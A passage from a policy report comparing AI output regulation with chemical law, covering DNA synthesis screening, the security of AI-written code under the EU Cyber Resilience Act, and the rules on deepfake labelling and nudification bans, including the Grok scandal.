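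Only Congress can extend the duty to the whole market. Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, have support from both parties, and NTI wants the next Congress to combine them. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in this rule, because it would bind DNA suppliers instead of them. However, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed the letter. Careful suppliers have their own reason to want a law, because it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

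The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. The proposal is wider than the American policy, but it is not yet law. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

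Britain's screening guidance for suppliers and customers, published in October 2024, is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism like the American funding condition. In August 2026 the government was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology, to prevent its misuse for biological weapons, according to the Singapore newspaper Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

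Foreign suppliers would have to comply with an American screening law to sell to American customers, who buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. They also warn that large suppliers can afford screening more easily than small ones and might try to shape the rules to their own advantage.

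Coverage outside the main markets is uneven. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without saying so. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, without making DNA expensive or slow to obtain for legitimate customers.

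They also want policies and disclosures to leave a criminal unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check suppliers. NIST could publish overall results, such as the share of suppliers that passed its tests, and give each supplier's results only to that supplier and the authorities.

### Rules for the models that design molecules

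Governments could also regulate biological and chemical design models. Some are small, specialised systems trained on proteins, DNA or chemical structures. General-purpose models can increasingly do the same work, as OpenAI's protein results show. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological AI tools, biological data and DNA screening.

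One approach is to make developers report their largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold at 10^23 training operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump has since revoked the order. Another is to restrict access, so that vetted scientists can use a risky tool but nobody can download it anonymously. A third is to control the most dangerous training data.

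The main objection is that small specialised models are cheap to train. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. Training a model with 10^23 operations would take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost around $170,000, not counting staff and failed attempts. A model trained with a tenth of the computation would cost about $17,000 and fall below the threshold. Many university groups could afford either, so a regulator would have to find and supervise far more developers than the handful that build the most advanced general-purpose models. A lower threshold would cover more of the risky models but also a great deal of ordinary medical research.

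Restricting access to a specialised tool may also achieve less if a general-purpose model can rebuild it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested one of OpenAI's models before its limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at protein-design work. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the test, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

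That finding weakens the case for controls on small tools but strengthens the case for safeguards on general-purpose models. These models can help someone with little training through many steps, and only a few companies run the most capable models. A filter on such a model can stop a dangerous request before a design exists, but it won't stop someone who uses an open-weight model without the filter.

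Data may be easier to control than computation. Alampara and colleagues note that experiments in chemistry are often expensive and most datasets are small. The same is largely true of dangerous biological experiments. If only a few laboratories can produce the data that would make a model dangerous, a government could supervise them more easily than it could supervise every buyer of computer chips. Supervision would have to begin before the data are published, and it could slow medical research that needs the same data.

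For small specialised models, DNA screening is probably more dependable than safeguards on the models themselves. A supplier can screen an order without knowing which model designed the sequence, how much the model cost to train or whether its developer obeyed the law. Screening doesn't cover poisons made by ordinary chemistry without DNA. For those, governments rely on the police and on controls over certain ingredients, and safeguards on models that could help design the poison are more valuable.

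## AI-written code

A program can run as soon as a model has written it, whereas a DNA supplier can refuse an order before the customer has the molecule. Chemical law also relies on units that have no obvious equivalent in software. TSCA and REACH regulate a substance and take its expected uses into account, and REACH sets a company's duties by the tonne.

### What would count as one substance, one new use or one tonne

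A solvent stays the same molecule for years, but a program may change several times a day. If each version counted as a new substance, a company would have to file a notice after correcting a spelling mistake. If a product counted as one substance while it kept its name, the company could rewrite almost all of it without filing a new notice. A sensible rule would cover only changes that affect safety, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it does. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests built from 150 real security flaws. The median repair changed 18 lines of code, in projects with a median of 70,000 lines.

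Authorship is no better as a dividing line. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions in the United States, but people and AI edit each other's code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) points out that human and AI code are often interleaved, and that the use of AI may leave no trace in a project's history.

Under TSCA, a company may have to notify EPA before it puts a chemical to a significant new use. Moving a script from its owner's laptop to a public website could similarly be a new use, because strangers could then misuse it. A change elsewhere in the same program can also make code dangerous. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote code that passed a fixed command to the operating system in an unsafe way. The code may not have been exploitable at the time, but an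 attacker could have taken control if a later version had let users type part of the command. The programmer who made that change might not have known there was anything to report.

Tonnage is a crude measure of exposure, so the nearest equivalent for code is probably the number of people or machines that run it. But copying code costs nothing, so a program can go from ten users to ten million without its maker building anything. Nobody reliably counts the copies of free software. A threshold based on users would also miss a program used only by one water company, even though many people depend on that company.

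### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is an output rule for software that deals with some of these problems. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, and sets the same requirements whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which the Act defines as whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. If a company sells an app written by an AI agent, the manufacturer is therefore that company rather than the agent's developer.

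The duties follow the life of the product:

1. Before sale, the manufacturer assesses the security risks and designs the product to meet the Act's requirements. The product must have no known exploitable flaws.
2. The manufacturer checks that the product complies. For most products it can do this itself, but products such as smart door locks, baby monitors and alarm systems need a stricter assessment.
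3. After sale, it must deal with newly discovered flaws and supply security updates, generally for at least five years.
4. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, or that a severe security incident has occurred, it must report this to the authorities.

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page by NCSC Ireland, the Irish cybersecurity authority. Manufacturers file reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For an exploited flaw, they must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the Italian software company noze, lists these reporting windows. The other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law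 firm BCLP.

Officials do not review an ordinary program before it goes on sale. In this respect the Act resembles REACH registration, except that the manufacturer keeps the file and shows it to the authorities when they ask. This avoids a queue like EPA's, but if nobody checks the files, they could have the same gaps as REACH dossiers.

The Act deals with changing code through the term "substantial modification". Such a change may trigger the compliance duties, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission published guidance on the term on 27 July 2026, and the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed it for reducing the risk that a routine security fix would bring a heavy burden. This matters because a rule that made fixes expensive would leave more flaws in place. The guidance isn't binding, so the courts may read the term differently.

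Most of the duties do not apply to software that was on sale before December 2027 unless its maker substantially modifies it, but the reporting duty applies regardless. TSCA made a similar concession for existing chemicals in 1976. The concession should matter less for software, because companies replace programs much faster than solvents, although the program in a factory's control system may run for twenty years.

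The Act covers downloaded apps but not web applications that run remotely, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It covers cloud software only if a product needs that software to work and the manufacturer is responsible for it, as with a service that lets people control their heating by phone. Another EU law covers many cloud companies.

A point-of-sale rule also can't cover a program that a company writes for its own use, because that program isn't on the market. This gap will probably grow, since AI makes it cheap for a company to have its own billing system written instead of buying one.

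### Lists of components

Most programs contain code that other people wrote. A software bill of materials lists these components in machine-readable form. From December 2027, manufacturers must draw one up for each product. It must cover at least the top-level components and doesn't have to be public, but the authorities can ask for it, as *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* explains.

The list is most useful after someone finds a flaw in a popular component. A manufacturer can search its lists and know within minutes which products need a repair. But lists that record only top-level components may miss some of those products. If an app contains component A, which contains component B, a list that names only A won't show that a flaw in B affects the app.

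When AI writes code, a component list may have nothing to record. A programmer who needed to read compressed files used to import a component with a name and a version number, but an AI agent may write a new function instead. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known flaws. They found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, and suggest that it spread because the projects used the same AI models, not because the same people maintained them. To trace such a flaw, a company would need a record of which model wrote which code, and the EU's component lists don't have to include one.

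### Liability for defective software

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies after a product has done harm. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by a defective product even if nobody was careless, and the Directive now expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims can also claim for psychological harm and for lost or corrupted data. The Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and the previous rules still apply to older products.

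Member states have to write the Directive into national law by the same date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. A victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law at first.

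The Directive eases the burden of proof more than TSCA did. A person whose insulin pump failed can't be expected to find the mistake in its code. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and the manufacturer has to show otherwise. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence in a form people can understand. In most countries, manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could become disputed for AI-written code, because an AI model may now easily find a flaw that no human tester would have found in 2024.

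The United States has no law like the Cyber Resilience Act that sets general security rules for software products. The federal government has relied more on its power as a customer. In 2021, President Biden ordered officials to write guidelines for the government's software suppliers, which included giving buyers a list of each product's components. Medical devices are an exception, and since 2023 makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to submit such a list when they apply to the FDA for approval. Compensation for harm caused by software depends mostly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

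### How often AI-written code is insecure

In laboratory tests, AI-written code is often insecure. The security company Veracode gave eleven new models 80 programming tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced secure code 68% of the time, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. The average for more than 100 models tested since the programme began is 56%, almost unchanged from the year before, according to Veracode's announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Models built for coding did no better than general ones. Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws, and it tested the models without the checks that a software company might add.

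Wu and colleagues tested six AI agents that could run and test their own code. They took 150 places where real software had contained a flaw, removed the code there and asked the agents to write it again at three scales, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack succeeded. Depending on the agent, between 74% and 91% of the results worked. However, the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of the tasks.

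One task was to import data from an uploaded archive. The agent Kimi K3 wrote a 207-line solution, tested it carefully and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used a standard file reader that executes instructions embedded in the file. Two other agents used the safe version of the same reader. A customer trying the safe and unsafe programs would have noticed no difference.

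The agents did best at preventing memory errors, which usually takes a check in the code they were already writing. They prevented leaks of private information in only 0.7% of tasks, because that depends on who is allowed to see what, which the instructions didn't specify.

These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult places where human programmers had already made mistakes, and much everyday code has no bearing on security. To study everyday code, Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 changes that AI tools had made to 6,299 public projects and ran automatic checks on the code before and after each change. About 1.7% of the changes introduced a possible security problem, and the tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Of all the problems they introduced, most of which were untidy code, 22.7% were still there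 in the latest version.

The study had no comparison group of human changes, so it doesn't show that AI is worse than people. *AI Code in the Wild* suggests that people still introduce most flaws. Humans had introduced more than 75% of the known flaws in its sample, and the AI flaws were about as severe. Attackers could reach a slightly larger share of the AI flaws over a network (87%, against 81% of the human ones). These comparisons depend on software that estimates whether AI wrote a piece of code, so the exact shares are uncertain.

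### More code for each reviewer

Even if AI code has no more flaws per line than human code, there is much more of it to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews. Output per developer reached about twice its earlier level in April 2026. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

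The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 afterwards, and the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall. But companies reverse changes that visibly break something, and a security flaw may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

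*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The full set of tools increased commits, the saved changes that record programmers' work, by 180%, but projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. People also didn't use new apps more in any of the four app marketplaces it checked. This is probably because people still have to review, combine and publish the code, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work.

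The two studies suggest that regulators should check software at release. A regulator reviewing every commit would have 2.8 times as many to check, while one reviewing every release would have only 1.3 times as many. Each release would be harder to review, though, because it would contain about twice as many commits.

AI reviewers could do much of the checking. Different models make different mistakes, so using several can catch more. At least one of the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested succeeded on 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and repair flaws in real projects without a hint, also found that no agent was best across all languages and types of flaw. Requiring a second model to examine the code before release would cost little and probably be worthwhile. It wouldn't be enough for a dialysis machine,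 since all six agents failed on the other 56% of the tasks.

### Who pays when code does harm

Suppose a small company sells an appointment app to clinics. An AI agent wrote the login page, an employee approved it without reading it closely, and the app relies on an open-source component that a volunteer maintains. A criminal breaks in and destroys patients' records.

EU law puts the main responsibility on the company that sold the app. The company chose the tools, could have tested the result, knew that the app would hold medical records and can buy insurance. The employee wouldn't normally pay damages, and a claim against the AI developer would be difficult. The model wrote the code but isn't inside the app, so it isn't a component in the usual sense. The company might sue the AI developer under their contract, if the contract doesn't exclude such claims.

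Volunteers are generally exempt under both EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover open-source software that its makers earn no money from, or people who only contribute code to someone else's project. This is a good rule, because a volunteer who earns nothing from a component can't insure against its use in a million products and would probably stop publishing it. Organisations that support important projects, called "stewards" in the Act, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy, and they must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). A manufacturer that repairs a flaw in an open-source component should also tell the people who maintain it, so that everyone else who uses the component can get the repair.

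Liability costs a company nothing until harm occurs, and it lets the company decide how much testing a recipe app deserves. But the seller may not have enough money to cover the damage. If the clinic app's maker has €50,000 and 20,000 patients each lose €100, it can pay only 2.5% of the €2 million damage. AI makes this more likely, because one person can now write and sell software that once needed a team. Compulsory insurance would help compensate patients, but it wouldn't restore the records.

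Checks before release are therefore worthwhile where a failure could kill someone or spread to many other systems. For most other software, the EU's approach is better. The maker checks its own product, repairs it for years and pays if it does harm. A duty that lasts for the life of the product suits code better than a single review, because the version a regulator approved may be replaced within a week.

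### Fixing the model or fixing every program

One improvement to a popular model can prevent the same mistake in thousands of future programs, and some improvements are very easy. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four of the agents after adding one sentence that asked for secure code. The table shows the share of tasks in which the code both worked and was secure.

| Agent's model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
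| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The sentence hardly affected how often the programs worked. Three of the models could evidently write more secure code than they did by default, and their developers could have made them do so without being asked. A rule on models could require developers to test for this gap and publish the results. It would place the duty on a few companies instead of millions of customers, many of whom don't know what to ask for.

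But even with the reminder, most of the code was insecure, and a better model may still copy mistakes from existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a real project, one of which contained less secure code elsewhere. On average, the agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often in that version. When asked to review their insecure code, the agents recognised the flaw about 70% of the time. Telling them to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

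Repairing the model also doesn't fix programs that already exist. Suppose a model has written a million programs and one in 500 has a certain flaw. If the developer then prevents 90% of new cases, the next million programs will include 200 flawed ones instead of 2,000, but the first 2,000 will stay flawed until someone repairs them. People who run an older open-weight model will keep producing the flaw at the old rate.

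Fixing the model is the better way to prevent common mistakes that look the same everywhere, such as using the unsafe file reader. It can't replace checks on programs, because a model can't apply a clinic's rules on who may see its records unless someone supplies them, and because people wrote most of the flawed code now in use. The two kinds of rule would work best with a duty to warn customers. A developer that discovers its model repeats a flaw could be required to tell them what to search for, much as a car maker recalls a faulty part. Customers could act on the warning only if they had recorded which code the model wrote. The company that He and colleagues studied already labelled its AI-written changes, so such records are practical, at least for a business that wants to keep them.

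## AI-generated images, audio and video

Nobody can recall a fake nude picture of a real person the way a software company can patch a security flaw, because the people who saved copies have no reason to give them up. Laws on synthetic media therefore try to stop people from publishing certain images, ensure viewers know which images AI made, or make websites take images down quickly.

| Type of rule | What it requires | Who must comply | Example |
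| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Not publishing certain content | Whoever publishes it | The criminal part of the US TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Label | Marking or disclosing AI content | AI companies and publishers | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act; China's labelling measures |
| Removal | Taking content down after a complaint | Online platforms | The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule |

Bans and removal duties can apply to an image regardless of how it was made. Labelling duties usually apply only to AI-generated content, so they are hard to enforce when nobody can tell how something was made. Process-based rules for crops have the same problem.

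### Bans and removal in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, contains a ban and a removal duty. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the ban took effect immediately and makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone, real or synthetic, without their consent.

Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request has had to remove the image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the duty covers websites and apps where users can post their own content. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, can seek a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation (FTC, 2026), so a site that ignored 100 requests could owe $5.3 million. The agency sent warning letters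 to a dozen websites as enforcement began, according to Newsroom America.

A victim doesn't have to prove that a picture is fake or find out which program made it. But the duty to remove the picture begins only after someone finds it and complains, and a cropped version may not count as an identical copy.

### Labelling in the EU and China

Article 50 of the AI Act divides transparency duties between the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers. The supplier of an image generator must mark its images in a way that software can read. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must tell viewers that it is one. Chatbot users must be told that they are not talking to a human. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).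 Deployers must also disclose some AI-written text on matters of public interest, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* notes.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it barely delayed the labelling duties. Companies whose systems were already on the market before 2 August got four extra months, until 2 December, to add the machine-readable marks. All of these labelling duties now apply.

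The marks must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account. Tools that only assist with standard editing, such as brightening a photo, are exempt. The maximum fine for breaking the marking rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

A voluntary code of practice gives companies more detailed guidance. A draft from December 2025 recommended combining several kinds of mark, because each can fail. A company that follows the code isn't legally presumed to have complied with the law. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can adopt binding common rules instead.

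China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, place more duties on platforms. AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check what users upload. They label a post as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated content if they detect signs of AI themselves. A user can ask for a file without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the AI service must keep a record for at least six months.

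Article 50 doesn't give platforms a similar duty to check. A company could therefore mark a video correctly, and a platform could remove the mark before any viewer learned of it.

### Watermarks and signed origin records

A watermark is a pattern that an AI system hides in the content itself, for example by making tiny changes to the colours of many pixels. People can't see it, but software can detect it. A good watermark survives some compression and cropping because the pattern is spread over the whole picture. Heavy editing can destroy it, and a detector built for one company's watermark generally can't read another's.

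A signed origin record is data attached to a file. It can identify the camera or AI system that made a picture and list later edits. The toolmaker signs the record digitally, so changing it without the signing key makes the signature invalid. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others support C2PA, the best-known standard. A record can carry much more information than a watermark, but a screenshot won't include it.

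An unmarked image may still be AI-generated, and a record of an image's origin can't prove that the scene it shows is genuine, because a real camera can photograph a staged event.

Tests in 2025 found that platforms often failed to use the marks. The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Both tests took place before the EU's duties began, so they don't measure how well those duties work.

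Partial labelling can even mislead people. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 videos are AI-generated and platforms label 30% of those. The 9,400 unlabelled videos still include 1,400 AI-generated ones, or about 15%, compared with 20% before labelling. A viewer who took a missing label as proof that a video was real would be wrong about one time in seven.

### Whether people read labels and believe them

To work, a label also has to change what viewers think. In experiments published in 2026 by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person, even if they had received a specific warning and believed it. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, AI-written arguments about public policy were about as persuasive with a label saying AI had written them as without one,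 even though most participants believed the label.

The first result is more worrying than the second, because the video was the only evidence for the confession. The second isn't necessarily a failure, since an argument can be good regardless of who wrote it. Neither experiment tested what happens when people see labels on hundreds of posts a day. They could start to ignore the labels or learn to look for them.

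Chemical labels have had the same problem for longer. EU law requires hazardous products to carry standard symbols, the word "Danger" or "Warning", and short phrases describing the hazard. In American experiments in the 1980s, Kip Viscusi and colleagues showed people different labels for household bleach and drain cleaner. More people said they would take precautions when the label described a specific risk and how to avoid it. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior at home, though, and research has repeatedly found that people look for warnings less on familiar products.

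The drain-cleaner label stays on the bottle, whereas a deepfake can lose its label. The drain-cleaner label also includes safety instructions, such as to wear gloves or keep the bottle away from children. A "Made with AI" label shows where a picture came from, but not whether it is harmful or what to do about it.

A label also does very little for the person in a fake nude picture, because the picture can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Labels are better suited to fraud and political deception, where the harm depends on someone believing the content.

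### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok often posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

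That is around 190 images a minute. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit ones. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how many images were illegal, but even a small fraction of three million would be a large number.

Governments mostly responded by pressuring the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own later that month. X first limited image generation on the network to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

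Spending five minutes on each of three million complaints would take a platform 250,000 hours, or a year's work for 125 people. A change to Grok's settings could prevent similar images as soon as it took effect. The scandal is therefore good evidence for regulating a widely used system as well as its outputs. But the change couldn't recall images that people had already saved, and anyone whose request Grok refused could look for a different app.

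xAI also went after individuals. It has sued users who it says evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The company says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against such uses.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The scandal prompted the EU to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported in May. The ban, which also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

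The ban covers only images, video and sound that realistically depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person in sexually explicit activity, and that were made without the person's explicit consent. It doesn't cover changing the background of an existing nude photo, cartoons, or pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. The scandal over Grok's output in January inspired the ban, but much of that output, including ordinary bikini pictures of adults, would fall outside it.

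The duties apply to companies and other organisations that supply or use AI systems. A company breaks the rule by putting a system on the market in either of two situations:

- The system is intended to make the prohibited content.
- The content is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

An organisation that uses a system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make the prohibited content.

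Michael McNamara, a member who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, called it an "outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for an app sold to undress people without their consent, but for a general image generator, the rule works more like a safety standard. The company can filter its training data, train the model to refuse requests, check finished images and investigate reports of misuse. These measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the content or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. When users get around them, the company must make reasonable corrections.

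In the EU ban, lawmakers used the harmful output to decide which systems to regulate, then placed the duty on the people who could change those systems. The ban isn't strictly an output rule, because it doesn't cover an image made by hand in an ordinary photo editor, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act would cover. It isn't purely a model rule either, because the regulation explicitly lets companies develop models technically able to make such images, and imposes duties only when a company supplies a system or an organisation uses one.

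This combination is sensible because an authority can test a system before anyone complains about a particular picture. Testing for child abuse material is awkward, since a tester who produces it may commit a crime. The regulation allows testing and police work where national law provides a defence.

The ban has several gaps. The AI Act doesn't treat someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so a schoolboy who uses it to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image would probably fall under criminal law instead. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise sharing such images when doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

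Open-weight models are another difficulty, because users run their own copies. Under the regulation, corrective measures should take into account how a model was released, and a great deal will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". The developer shouldn't escape responsibility if a user can remove a filter by changing one setting, but responsibility belongs mostly to the user if removing it requires retraining the model on thousands of images.

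The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification app with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which a profitable operator might treat as a business expense. Authorities would have to rely more on ordering the app off the market.

Companies also don't yet have final guidelines on the ban. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

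### The free-speech objection

Images and videos can be art, journalism or satire, so a rule that stops someone from making or publishing them may violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Chemical bans seldom raise free speech questions because people don't make chemicals to express opinions.

Minnesota's ban on nudification technology is now testing this in court. Since 1 August 2026, it has barred website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic intimate body parts not shown in an identifiable person's original photo. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The state senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one member of the lower house supported it.

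xAI sued at the end of July, arguing that the law restricts protected speech. A federal judge refused to block it in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the timeline). On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Neither decision settles whether the law is constitutional.

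Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, condemns nudification apps but thinks the Minnesota law is far too broad. The state has defended the law as a response to child sexual abuse material. Masnick replies that such material was already illegal and that nothing in the new law is limited to children.

Masnick compares the law with an earlier Minnesota statute against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law restricting speech to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The statute met this standard because it covered only a precisely defined type of image, shared intentionally and without consent, when the person sharing it knew or should have known that the subject expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, journalism and scientific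 research.

That ruling shows that a state can restrict intimate images without violating the First Amendment, but it concerned people who shared images. A rule on toolmakers raises a further problem because filters make mistakes. If an image generator received a million lawful requests for pictures of people and wrongly refused 1% of them, it would block 10,000 lawful images, perhaps including medical drawings and political cartoons. A company that risked $500,000 for each illegal image would have good reason to choose an even stricter filter.

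The EU answers this objection in the preamble to its ban. It says the rule is proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows images made with consent and requires only reasonable safeguards for general-purpose systems. The preamble specifically protects medical uses and virtual try-on tools for clothes. These limits resemble the ones that saved Minnesota's older law. An American legislature could borrow them, although no US court has ruled on the EU's wording.

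Removal duties can also suppress lawful speech. A platform that wrongly keeps an image may owe $53,088, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. A cautious platform will therefore remove a disputed image, so someone could get a news photo taken down by filing a false complaint. A right of appeal and penalties for deliberately false complaints would reduce the problem without making victims wait longer.

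The objection is stronger for political content than for fake nudes. A court can ask whether someone consented to a nude picture, but deciding whether an edited video of a politician is deceptive or satirical takes much more judgement. The government making the rule may also be the target of the satire. A label is a milder response because it leaves the video online, and Article 50 lets obvious satire and art carry a less intrusive disclosure. Labels still force people to say something, as the warning on drain cleaner does, but US courts accept factual warnings on products more readily than restrictions on political speech.

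### After a copy has spread

In late September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues looked for traces of sexual deepfakes of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They searched for each name on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography or similar material and found results for 50 members (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament.

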